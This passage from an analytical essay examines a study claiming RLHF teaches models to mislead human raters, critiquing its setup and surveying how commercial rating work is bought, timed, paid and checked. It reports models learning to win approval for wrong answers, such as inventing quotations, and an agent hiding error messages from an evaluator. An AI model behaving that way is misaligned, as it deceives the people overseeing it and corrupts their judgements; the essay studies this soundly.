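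But the policy received most programming problems in full, and the reward came from running its program on two tests. Passing two tests is weak evidence that a program works, but the reward model for the reading task had nothing to check an argument against. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming effect. They did few experiments on this task beyond confirming that the released starting model was right about 35% of the time, close to the original figure.

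The result least vulnerable to their criticism also has the weakest statistical support. It came from training with a fixed rule as the reward, so it cannot show what would have happened with a reward model trained on programmers' judgements.

### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues first published their findings in December 2025, along with a reply from researchers from the original study. The later version in ICLR Blogposts reduces the reply to one sentence.

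In their reply, the authors describe the study as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately train under flawed conditions to see what the flaw does. They say they chose weak reward models on purpose but did not intend the model to deceive people. They had not prompted it to deceive, given it deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that an exploitable reward does not by itself make the resulting misbehaviour intentional, since reward models learned from human preferences and simple automatic scores can both be exploited. They add that fooling a flawed reward model is quite different from fooling a person, so the effect on the raters was unintended. They also accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

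Wen and colleagues claim that the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". The training was innocuous in the sense that nobody asked the models to mislead, but it could still have been unusual. A model organism with deliberately weakened supervision cannot show that the practices are standard unless companies weaken supervision in the same way.

The reply says that truncating long texts, as the study did with its stories, is common in popular training software, including trlx, the library the study used. It acknowledges that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have the computing power to train on long texts but says that many other companies might not, without giving figures. Default truncation in software does not show that developers routinely train on questions whose answers have been cut off. A developer who noticed the problem would presumably raise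 the limit or drop the questions, and the original setup used barely an eighth of the length its model could accept.

The authors reply that real raters do not have time to check a long article for every answer, and that they withheld the article from the reward model to imitate this limit. They compare the setup to earlier research on debate, in which judges also had less information than the models they were judging.

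*QuALITY* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, told checkers who had no time limit to read each passage carefully, and estimated that a set of questions about one long article would take 45 to 55 minutes. The raters in the main study had three minutes per question. Even before the model's training, they were not much better than guessing, so access to the article helped them less than one might expect.

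Still, a hurried rater with the article can do something that a reward model without it cannot: look for one quotation. Suppose raters approve a plain argument half the time. They approve one with an invented quotation 80% of the time, unless they search for the quotation, fail to find it and reject the answer. If they search in a fraction $c$ of cases, inventing a quotation pays only when

$$0.8(1-c) > 0.5, \quad \text{that is, when } c < 0.375$$

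With these hypothetical numbers, inventing quotations would have no advantage if raters checked three in every eight. A judge without the text cannot check any, so $c = 0$ and inventing quotations always has an advantage. Raters who are short of time check fewer quotations but can still check some, so training can have very different results with them than with judges who lack the text.

The source of the judgements also fits the defence poorly. The verdicts came from Khan and colleagues' judges, who had no time limit. These judges did not have the whole story either, but they could see whether a quotation was genuine, and in some arrangements they heard an opposing argument. The reward model learned from their verdicts without any of those aids, so it represents careful people without the evidence they used, which is not much like a person in a hurry. A closer imitation would train the reward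 model on hurried verdicts and give it the same document that the raters had. Even if each rater checked quotations only occasionally, the reward model could in principle learn from thousands of such verdicts that arguments with unsupported quotations tend to lose.

The defence also covers only one of the two gaps, because a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding the document from the policy. Theoretical work suggests that restricting the evaluator's view can be enough to make RLHF favour the wrong behaviour. In one example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent carries out tasks in a user's terminal and the evaluator sees only a log file. RLHF can then favour an agent that hides error messages, which leads the evaluator to overestimate how well it did, or one that fills the log with unnecessary detail so that the evaluator does not underestimate it. Partial information on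 the human side is realistic to study, but an experiment on it could have given the policy the whole document.

In production, a user may ask about an obscure fact that the model never learned and the rater has no time to look up. The policy then has the same incentive to bluff as in the reading task. Cutting the stories created this situation for nearly nine in ten training questions, and the proportion is probably lower in an ordinary mix of prompts. The reading results therefore probably overstate how much RLHF increases rater exploitation when developers supply the relevant documents, though measuring by how much would require a new human study. The results may be a better guide to questions that neither the policy nor the rater can answer.

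No independent group appears to have filled that gap, and the original interpretation is still cited. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which studies how later training affects models' use of citations, calls the original experiment its closest precedent and describes it as showing that models trained on human feedback learn to mislead evaluators without being trained to.

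## What can outsiders know about commercial preference collection?

The defence of the main study rests partly on the claim that commercial raters have no time to check a long document. Outsiders cannot confirm this directly. They know a fair amount about who sells ratings to whom and how a purchase works, but much less about what raters do in the few minutes they spend reading two answers and picking one.

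### From developer to rater

Developers of large models usually buy ratings from data vendors, which find raters, give them tasks and deliver their judgements. A vendor may subcontract some of the hiring. Google's vendor, the Hitachi-owned firm GlobalLogic, employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Two people on the same Google project can therefore have different employers and different terms. For one OpenAI project, the vendor Mercor organises the work through a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* (2026).

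The choice of vendor may affect the ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset that used two vendors. Scale AI supplied raters for general questions, science and code, and Translated supplied raters for languages other than English. Scale's raters tended to find one answer clearly better, while Translated's tended to judge the two answers nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale trains its raters, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. But the coding prompts came from the same collection, and Scale's raters judged those answers much as they judged the others. This slightly favours the training explanation, although two pieces of code may differ more in quality than two answers to an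 everyday question.

A long chain of contractors also makes it harder to find out the conditions raters work under, perhaps even for the developer. The developer knows what it asked the vendor for, but it may not know what a subcontractor's team leader told the raters.

### One purchase, week by week

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a typical purchase from the buyer's side. Lambert once worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, on a team that commissioned human data in much the same way as the large laboratories. His account is therefore well informed, but developers with much bigger budgets may get different terms.

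The buyer first has to find a vendor with available raters. Vendors favour customers that are well known or have large budgets, and often discount the first batches to win further business. Their standard terms often forbid the buyer to release the data, so a developer may be unable to publish it even if it wants to. Once they have a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on instructions, which can be a long document covering priorities and difficult cases. For mathematics or code, where demand is high, the buyer may have to book raters weeks ahead.

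The ratings then arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. A small contract costs roughly \$500,000. Larger ones vary widely, and Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of ratings never contribute to a final model.

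The deliveries continue even if training goes badly, so a team new to RLHF may then spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

A laboratory study is more like the first week of a commercial rating contract than the last, because the raters are new to the task and the researchers have little time to refine the instructions in response to the raters' mistakes. A developer that discards its worst early batches probably trains on better ratings than newcomers would produce, so a study may overstate how many errors reach the reward model.

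I doubt that discarding ratings helps as much with rater exploitation. A buyer can spot careless work, such as ratings that ignore the instructions, but a rating that favours a convincing wrong answer looks like any other. Whoever decides what to discard may also find the answer convincing.

### A larger and more specialised workforce

Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Mint carried, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026, the technology news site 404 Media obtained an internal document showing that a single OpenAI project can include more than ten thousand contractors (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

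These figures do not measure how many people compare answers. One of the Mercor contractors in the *Journal*'s story captions video clips and rates generated clips, and another critiques news articles written by a model. Hiring figures also include people who left after a few weeks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity estimate that developers rely on tens of thousands of data workers, but they concede that public data cannot establish the number.

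Even when a commercial workforce is large, each rater may get little practice on a given project. More than 6,400 people contributed to HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains about 40,500 comparisons with three to five independent ratings each. The average is roughly 20 to 30 ratings per person, not counting ratings of comparisons that Wang and colleagues later removed. Some people presumably did hundreds and others only a few, and many may have had experience from other projects. Still, the average is closer to a participant's workload in an experiment than one might expect.

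Vendors are also recruiting more specialists. Mercor advertises for astronomers, lawyers, psychologists and poets, and offers dermatologists up to \$250 an hour. For HelpSteer3-Preference, raters of scientific answers needed a relevant degree and raters of code needed experience in software engineering. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists even though they could use the strongest models as raters instead.

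Studies that use general freelancers may therefore overstate the problem for technical subjects, but only if commercial specialists get questions in their own field. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a project recruited experts in particular areas of biology and then gave everyone the same work, whether or not they had an advanced degree.

### Technical reports and released datasets

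Developers describe their own methods in technical reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and cover its tests and risks. They know what they did, so omissions are a bigger worry than outright errors. Anthropic's reports on early versions of Claude showed its rating screen, and Meta's report on Llama 2 described collecting data in 14 stages. But these reports are several years old, and outsiders can't tell how much of the process is still in use.

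AI companies normally don't release their instructions for raters, according to Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, which is based on the textbook. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may come from changes in the index, since the team rewrote many indicators and added companies. Developers usually published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

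Three of the indicators cover the main sources of human-made data, the instructions for producing it, and the workers' pay, location and protections. As the paper defines them, none covers how long raters spend on an item or how often they agree. A developer could therefore satisfy all three and still leave out much of what a comparison with laboratory studies requires.

Released datasets are more informative, because anyone can examine the ratings. HelpSteer3-Preference comes with the raters' guidelines, the names of the vendors and the rule for filtering ratings. It also shows that a published agreement rate can be misleading. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But they calculated it after keeping only the three ratings of each pair of responses that agreed best, and dropping pairs on which even those three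 were far apart.

Suppose five people compare answers A and B on a scale from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better), and give these invented ratings:

$$+2,\quad +2,\quad +1,\quad -2,\quad -3$$

The average is zero, so the group has no overall preference. The filter keeps the first three ratings, whose average of 1.67 rounds to 2, and the dataset records that B is better. This improves the data if the other two raters were careless, but if they noticed a false claim in B that everyone else missed, the filter has removed the only ratings that penalised it. The agreement rate is the same in both cases.

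The dataset also cannot show how a model adapts to its raters, because none of the models was being trained on these ratings during collection. The answers come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. Researchers can still use the dataset to see which qualities people prefer.

Openness on this scale is unusual. Lambert writes in the textbook that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) has fully open human preference data released with the methods used to collect it. In the lecture he says only that very few do. He gives NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the leading examples in both. NVIDIA collected HelpSteer3-Preference to publish it, so it may have taken more care than developers take with data they keep private. If so, outsiders who treat the dataset as typical will overestimate the quality of commercial ratings.

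### The 2025 survey of data workers

Workers can describe conditions that no dataset records. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour on average. The two organizations tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks.

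Nobody has a full list of data workers, so the researchers could not have drawn a random sample. In a random sample of 160, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Here the bigger uncertainty is who chose to answer, and no formula accounts for that. If 30% of all raters thought their deadlines were too short, and those raters were three times as likely as the others to fill in a survey about working conditions, they would make up 56% of the respondents. Fear could bias the sample in the other direction, since many workers have signed non-disclosure agreements and can easily lose access to work.

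The respondents also did a wide range of jobs, including evaluating language models, rating search results, writing content and checking material for internet safety. The report shows their job titles as a word cloud, so readers cannot tell how many compared chatbot answers. Kirn Gill II, whom it quotes several times, ranks two versions of Google's search results side by side for the vendor Telus. He compares two options, as in preference collection, but judging a page of links is different from checking whether a paragraph is true.

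Respondents named 28 vendors, and a tenth of respondents did not disclose their employer. That leaves an average of about five people per vendor, far too few to compare vendors. Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize had the most respondents. Mercor appears only among the additional employers, so the survey probably provides little information about the specialists Mercor was hiring that year.

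Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. It gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, and describes 31% as "nearly a quarter". These errors don't change the broad findings, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

The survey is much better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is. If a Telus rater and a former worker on another platform both describe timers that can make them lose pay, such timers very probably exist at more than one company, regardless of how the researchers found the two people. Finding raters through a union's contacts helps here, because workers may tell a union what they would not tell an employer. But the survey cannot establish that most raters of frontier models (the most capable models of the leading developers) work under such timers, or how many minutes a typical comparison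 takes.

### Leaks, lawsuits and company statements

Outsiders usually get their closest view of current work at a frontier developer from leaked documents. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses internal documents and real prompts to describe an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarise what the user wanted and score several versions of the reply from one to seven.

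Tom's Hardware reports in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* that Project Lily's reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy. This matters for rater exploitation because a reply with a subtle error could receive a high score without anyone having looked for the error. In the main laboratory study, raters had to decide whether each answer was correct, so the study may understate how many errors get past raters in a project like this one. But Tom's Hardware infers that other teams at OpenAI check accuracy separately. If they do, the effect on training depends on how OpenAI combines the scores, which no outlet has reported.

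Tom's Hardware, International Business Times and The Insider all relied on 404 Media's investigation for their reports, so their agreement does not make the original account more likely to be right. The Insider notes that the leaked material does not identify which model the ratings help to train.

Company documents show what workers were told to do, but only people who were there can say whether workers followed those instructions. In his second article, Cox quotes rules that forbid contractors to use AI for their ratings, and a contractor who claims that colleagues do so "all the time". The rules are well documented, but the claim about how often people break them comes from one anonymous person. Another contractor also told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI.

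Another contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes choosing the worst one on purpose. We cannot tell from one person's account how common this is. It also differs from rater exploitation, because random choices add noise to the ratings without favouring convincing errors over plain but correct answers.

Court filings could reveal more than a leak, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents. But a complaint sets out one side's allegations, courts may seal commercial secrets, and a settlement can end a case before much evidence becomes public. Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, for \$1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. Cox mentions lawsuits alleging that an overly sycophantic ChatGPT model contributed to several suicides. Cases like these might reveal how OpenAI collected its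 ratings, but only if the parties needed that evidence and the court made it public.

Company statements are most useful when they concede something. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people review real conversations to improve its models, but said it uses only conversations from users who have allowed it. This is good evidence that human feedback still has a role at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how large that role is. Mercor said that it invests heavily in detecting AI use and removes anyone it catches. It didn't give a detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it catches nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Vendors' claims about their customers also need checking, since Lambert reports that some vendors have publicly listed companies they had never worked with.

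### What developers have not published

For current frontier models, four facts would make the comparison with laboratory studies much easier, and outsiders have only indirect evidence about each.

| Fact | Closest public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Workers' accounts of time estimates and timers, collected by AWU-CWA and TechEquity | How many minutes raters spend on a comparison, and how much this varies |
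| Agreement between raters | Wang and colleagues' kappa of 0.89, after filtering | Agreement before filtering, on the developer's own prompts |
| Rejection rules | Wang and colleagues' filter; the signs of AI use that Cox describes | How many ratings vendors reject, and whether a rater who spots an error that others missed is marked down |
| Balance of human and AI feedback | Lambert's judgement that it is unknown | The share of comparisons that people make, and how developers train and check the AI judges |

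The balance of human and AI feedback may matter most, because it determines how much human error affects training. If a developer uses an AI judge for nearly all comparisons, the policy learns to satisfy that judge, and a study in which hurried people supply every rating would describe the developer's training poorly. The policy may still learn to mislead people, since a judge trained on human preferences can inherit people's tendency to favour confident answers. Developers' practices probably differ too. In the index's 2024 edition, several companies disclosed that they used no human labour to create training data.

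Even a developer may not know exactly how much of its preference data reflects human rather than AI judgment. If a contractor secretly asks a chatbot which answer is better, the developer records the chatbot's choice as a human one. OpenAI's reviewers have to catch this by looking for repetitive wording, odd punctuation or suspiciously fast work, because their instructions forbid detection software as unreliable.

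It is unclear whether any law in force requires developers to publish these facts. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but the summary need not include how long raters worked or how often they agreed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is mainly about catastrophic risks. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher on transparency than those that had not. Most of the difference came from disclosures about how people may use the models, not how the companies made them.

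## How much time do raters get for each item?

Developers do not publish how long their raters spend on a comparison, but a laboratory study can set a limit. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program, limits they describe as "decent yet not redundant". They took both limits from earlier research, not from a company's rating schedule.

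The time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models. For the reading task, the training judgements were either untimed or votes from Chatbot Arena visitors. Wen and colleagues roughly guess that these visitors may spend about a minute on each vote. In commercial work, the people whose judgements become training data can also face deadlines.

### Hard limits, estimates and quotas

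Commercial projects limit raters' time in several ways, which affect judgement differently. A hard limit closes the task when time runs out. An estimate is the time a vendor expects a task to take, and a rater can take longer but may lose pay or good standing. A quota is the number of tasks a rater must finish in a day or week, so they can spend longer on a difficult answer by hurrying through easy ones.

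A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's task platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that tasks on some projects expired after an hour and that anyone who had not finished lost the whole hour's pay. A Telus worker said the estimated time for checking a YouTube video for rule violations was five minutes, even if the video ran for three hours, and that a worker who took ten minutes was paid for five.

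Time estimates seem to be common. Among the survey's self-selected respondents, 69% had an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of those thought it was often too short for accurate work. If all 160 respondents answered the question, at least a third of the sample thought their time was often too short, though many respondents did not compare chatbot answers.

More than 60% of raters at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so every week. These choices affect which answers are judged in a hurry. If raters skip the longest and most difficult answers, fewer of those are rushed, unless the next rater faces the same deadline.

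The longest public record of rater deadlines is for Google's chatbots, though it comes from workers and leaked documents. In 2023, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cited a Bloomberg report that contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer from Bard, Gemini's predecessor.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a *Guardian* investigation based on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. One had 30 minutes per task when she started rating Gemini's answers, but six months later she had only 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another had ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day, though she mostly screened disturbing material. Managers first told a third, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, not to worry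 about time, then asked why she had spent an hour on one task. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done", which sounds more like a quota than a time limit for each item.

Google told the *Guardian* that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, the raters are more like the people who evaluate models in a laboratory study than those who supply its training data. Their ratings could still influence which version of a model Google releases, so errors they miss may matter even if no reward model is trained on the ratings.

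Accounts from 2026 describe similar pressure elsewhere. A contractor on a project for a leading AI laboratory told bianet, a Turkish news site, that the client had sharply cut the time for each task and that tasks over the limit went unpaid. In an essay summarised by Infobae, Julián Posada of Yale cites the journalist Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 platform workers, nearly all of whom described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. Both reports suggest that deadlines have tightened, but neither gives the number of minutes allowed per task.

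Some work takes much longer. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, a Mercor contractor recalls tasks that took several hours each. She and her colleagues wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. This is a different task from a preference comparison, which may take only a few minutes. But a developer could use such criteria to score many later answers automatically, so a score computed in seconds may depend on hours of careful human work.

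Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor uses time-tracking software to check that contractors are working during the hours they bill. This does not necessarily limit how long they spend on any one item, so it is not evidence of a deadline either.

### Time allowed and time needed

To compare two settings, we need to know how much time raters have relative to how much the task requires. Three minutes is plenty for rating a two-line answer but far too little for a long document.

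A 5,000-token passage contains about 3,750 words, at the usual rough rate of three words to four tokens. An adult reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute would need about 16 minutes to read it, but Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes. In that time they could read about 720 words, a fifth of the passage, if they ignored the question and the model's argument. They therefore had to skim or look for the parts that the argument mentioned.

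The Gemini rater had more time even after her time limit fell to 15 minutes. One of her colleagues described choosing between two responses to each prompt. Reading two 500-word responses would take about four minutes, leaving 11 minutes to check facts and enter ratings.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows how long people take over a similar amount of text.

 

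For a 2026 paper, seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The median comparison took 5.2 minutes, which leaves about a minute and a half to judge the two stories after reading them at an ordinary speed.

| Task | Words to read | Reading time | Time allowed or taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a passage (Wen and colleagues) | 3,750 | 16 min | 3 min allowed |
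| Two Gemini responses (worker's account) | about 1,000 | 4 min | 15 min allowed |
| Two short stories (seven annotators) | about 900 | 4 min | 5.2 min taken (median) |

Individual annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest annotator would have had to read 500 words a minute to get through every word, with no time left for the ratings, so that person probably skimmed. Yet leaving out the fastest annotator changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the slower ones. The stories had no right answers, so this does not show that skimming is harmless when a response may contain a false claim.

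Rating an item takes longer than reading it. According to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, Outlier asks workers in its general instructions to read the earlier conversation, assess two responses, choose the better one and explain the choice. Checking a single claim may mean finding and reading another document.

The time needed also depends on what the developer wants. In its guidelines for Bard, Google told raters to judge some answers from their existing knowledge or a quick web search, adding that "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science reports that one training example involved Bard's dosage advice for a blood pressure drug. Three minutes might be enough to follow those guidelines but too short to discover that a dose is wrong. For rater exploitation, the relevant time is how long it takes to find the error, whether or not the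 instructions require raters to look for it.

### A simple model of detection

Some raters will find a flaw sooner than others. Suppose the time they need follows an exponential distribution with a mean of six minutes. This describes a search in which the chance of success in the next minute is always the same (here about 15%), however long the rater has already looked. The probability of finding the flaw within $t$ minutes is

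$$P(\text{found within } t) = 1 - e^{-t/6}$$

That gives 39% in three minutes, 81% in ten and 92% in fifteen. The six-minute mean is purely illustrative.

In the formula, the chance of finding a flaw depends on the ratio of the time allowed to the mean time needed to find it. If a flaw in a long report takes 30 minutes to find on average, a rater with 15 minutes has a 39% chance of finding it, the same as a rater with three minutes and a flaw that takes six minutes on average. A long deadline can therefore restrict raters as much as a short laboratory limit does.

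Rater exploitation concerns the change that training causes, so the model must also include the effect of training. Suppose raters accept every wrong answer whose flaw they have not found, and training doubles the mean time to find it from six minutes to twelve.

| Time limit | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85% | 92% | 7 points |
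| 3 minutes | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| 8 minutes | 26% | 51% | 25 points |
| 20 minutes | 4% | 19% | 15 points |

Training raises the number of missed errors most when raters have about eight minutes per item. Raters with only one minute already miss most flaws, so training can add few mistakes, while raters with much more time still find most of the better-hidden flaws. On these assumptions, short deadlines do not always exaggerate rater exploitation. A study with a three-minute limit would overstate how many errors get past raters who have eight minutes, but understate how much training raises that number.

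The model fails when a rater lacks the knowledge to recognise the flaw. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on new guidance for GlobalLogic's raters. They could no longer skip a prompt for requiring specialist knowledge, and had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. But one rater told the *Guardian* that he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics despite having "no knowledge" of the topics.

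If only half the raters could ever find a particular flaw, the detection rates would halve, to 20% in three minutes, 41% in ten and 46% in fifteen. More time would not raise detection above 50% unless raters used it to learn the subject or find someone who knew it.

The model also does not account for tiredness. After losing her first project without warning, the Mercor contractor in 凤凰网's feature started a second one, rating chatbot conversations, on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. Her chance of noticing an error probably fell as she got tired.

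### Experiments on time

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, randomly assigned 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to do the same task. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. Participants read seven documents about a company that had contaminated a town's water, some less trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay on whether the town should accept the company's offer. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some only near the beginning or end, and some not at all.

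| Measure | No chatbot, 10 → 30 minutes | Chatbot throughout, 10 → 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Essay score | 2.75 → 5.76 | 3.49 → 4.71 |
| Documents whose trustworthiness participants judged correctly | 35% → 44% | 28% → 34% |
| Factual statements judged correctly | 50% → 58% | 50% → 59% |

The essay score counted valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on their trustworthiness, with deductions for errors. Extra time more than doubled the score for people working alone but raised it much less for those with the chatbot. This may be relevant to raters, who usually see a model's answer from the start. If the answer shapes how they think about the question, extra time may not lead to much more independent thought.

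The factual statements are closer to what a rater judges, and on these, extra time improved results by eight or nine percentage points with or without the chatbot. The simple model, with a mean of 20 minutes, would predict a rise in detection from 39% to 78%. The comparison is loose because participants judged the statements after finishing the essay and "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, but it still gives reason to doubt that tripling raters' time would nearly double the errors they catch.

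The chatbot in this experiment was not trained to win approval for wrong answers, and Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests where it misrepresented a document. Their results therefore show little about how extra time helps people resist a convincing error. They also cite an experiment by Gonthier in which time pressure impaired people's reasoning and made them rely more on mental shortcuts. A policy that has learned to produce the cues those shortcuts rely on would get higher ratings from people under such pressure.

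More time may also lead raters to see errors where there are none. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests this may have happened to some participants who spent longer checking suggested annotations, some of which contained planted errors. But the participants chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may simply have been less certain. If extra time does cause false alarms, raters would approve fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones, and training would then reward correctness less reliably.

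None of these experiments varied how long people had to judge answers from a model trained on approval. They support the general expectation that rushed people judge worse, but they cannot show how a longer time limit would change the 24-point rise in false positives on Wen and colleagues' reading task.

### Short answers and long ones

For short chat answers, laboratory time limits like those in the reading task probably overstate how many errors raters miss for lack of time. A contractor with 15 minutes for two 500-word responses can read both and check several claims, while Wen and colleagues' raters did not have time to read the passage. This argument is weaker for chatbot users and public voters, who have no deadline but may choose to spend a minute or less. It is less clear whether the reading task also overstates the effect of training, because a very tight limit can hide some of that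 effect.

For long outputs, the bias can go the other way. The former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about projects where workers were expected to average five minutes per task but had to read, grade and comment on essay-length text. Just reading a 2,000-word essay takes more than eight minutes. Commercial raters with so little time might miss more errors in a long program than the programmers in the main study, who had ten minutes and used about nine. Outsiders don't know how long commercial raters usually get for programs, so the programming results could overstate or understate how many errors those raters miss.

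For specialist outputs, who rates the item may matter more than the deadline. A Spanish mathematician on Outlier told La Nación that he often writes a prompt himself and then compares two responses, at least one of which must contain an error. Because he knows the subject and knows there is a mistake to find, a study of general freelancers who get no such warning would overstate how often someone like him misses it. Wen and colleagues' study may understate how often a generalist rating an answer about astrophysics approves a mistake, because they chose questions that a careful reader could settle from the passage and screened out weak raters.

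The main study may also understate the effect of hurried training data. Its judges had no time limit, so they could reject false claims that a contractor working to a five-minute estimate would never have checked.

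## How are raters paid and checked?

Raters on the main study's reading task earned \$3 for a correct judgement and \$1.50 for a wrong one. At three minutes an item, that comes to \$30 to \$60 an hour, two to four times the \$15 median that AWU-CWA and TechEquity found among US data workers.

The pay scheme did little to separate careful raters from guessers. Tossing a coin would have earned an average of \$2.25 an item, or \$45 an hour at the same pace. In the version with untimed judgements, the published error rates imply that the real raters averaged about \$47 an hour on answers from before training and \$42 on answers from after it. They still used their full three minutes, either because they wanted to do the job properly or because they expected the researchers to notice if they didn't.

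For programs, Wen and colleagues concede that their payments were not a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn most on average by reporting their true confidence. Suppose a programmer thinks a verdict has probability $p$ of being right. Full confidence earned \$9 or \$1 and 75% confidence earned \$4 or \$2, so the expected payments in dollars are

$$\text{full confidence: } 9p + (1-p) = 1 + 8p \qquad\qquad \text{75\% confidence: } 4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$$

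Full confidence pays more whenever $p$ is above one sixth, and no one prefers a verdict they think is less than 50% likely to be right. A programmer who cared only about money would therefore have claimed certainty every time. These programmers did not, so pay rules are an uncertain guide to what raters do. After the model's training, they approved more wrong programs, mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the programmers knew the problems were hard.

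### Advertised rates and earnings

Commercial rates vary widely. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who rates chatbot answers on Outlier. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes a friend who writes mathematics questions there. Posada's essay for the magazine Rest of World gives Outlier's advertised rates in several countries. Infobae repeats these rates, as does Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to \$180 an hour*. Mint gives some of Mercor's rates.

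| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Part-time employees in the US survey | \$14.60 (median) |
| Independent contractors in the US survey | \$20.50 (median) |
| Journalist on Outlier | \$17 to \$20 on most projects |
| Mathematics on Outlier | \$50 advertised; \$25 for reviewing other people's questions |
| Poets at Mercor | up to \$150 |
| US doctors on Outlier | up to \$180 |
| Swahili speakers in Tanzania on Outlier | up to \$12.50 |
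| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines on Outlier | up to \$7.50 |

The pay gap between the doctors and the Tagalog speakers partly reflects medical knowledge. Cook says the two groups do the same work, but Infobae describes doctors designing complex cardiac cases.

Advertised rates can be much higher than what people earn. Half of the tasks that circe's friend received were reviews at \$25, which would bring the average down to \$37.50 if the two kinds took equally long. He also earned nothing for a question that the model solved too quickly. In the US survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. At the median of \$15 an hour for 29 paid hours, three unpaid hours reduce the effective rate to about \$13.60, and eight reduce it to \$11.80. Monthly earnings also vary widely. In a study of 35 European Outlier workers, reported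 by La Nación, the average was €1,214, but some made over €4,000 and others barely €100.

The study's pay was therefore generous for a generalist and ordinary for a specialist. A more important difference is that the pay depended on whether raters were right.

### Does money buy better judgement?

Wen and colleagues could pay raters for correctness because they already had the answers, whereas a developer buys judgements mostly because it lacks them. If the developer already knew which of two replies to a medical question was right, it could train on that directly.

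Unlike commercial raters, laboratory raters may thus have a financial reason to look for errors. If money improves raters' judgement, the study would understate how many errors commercial raters miss.

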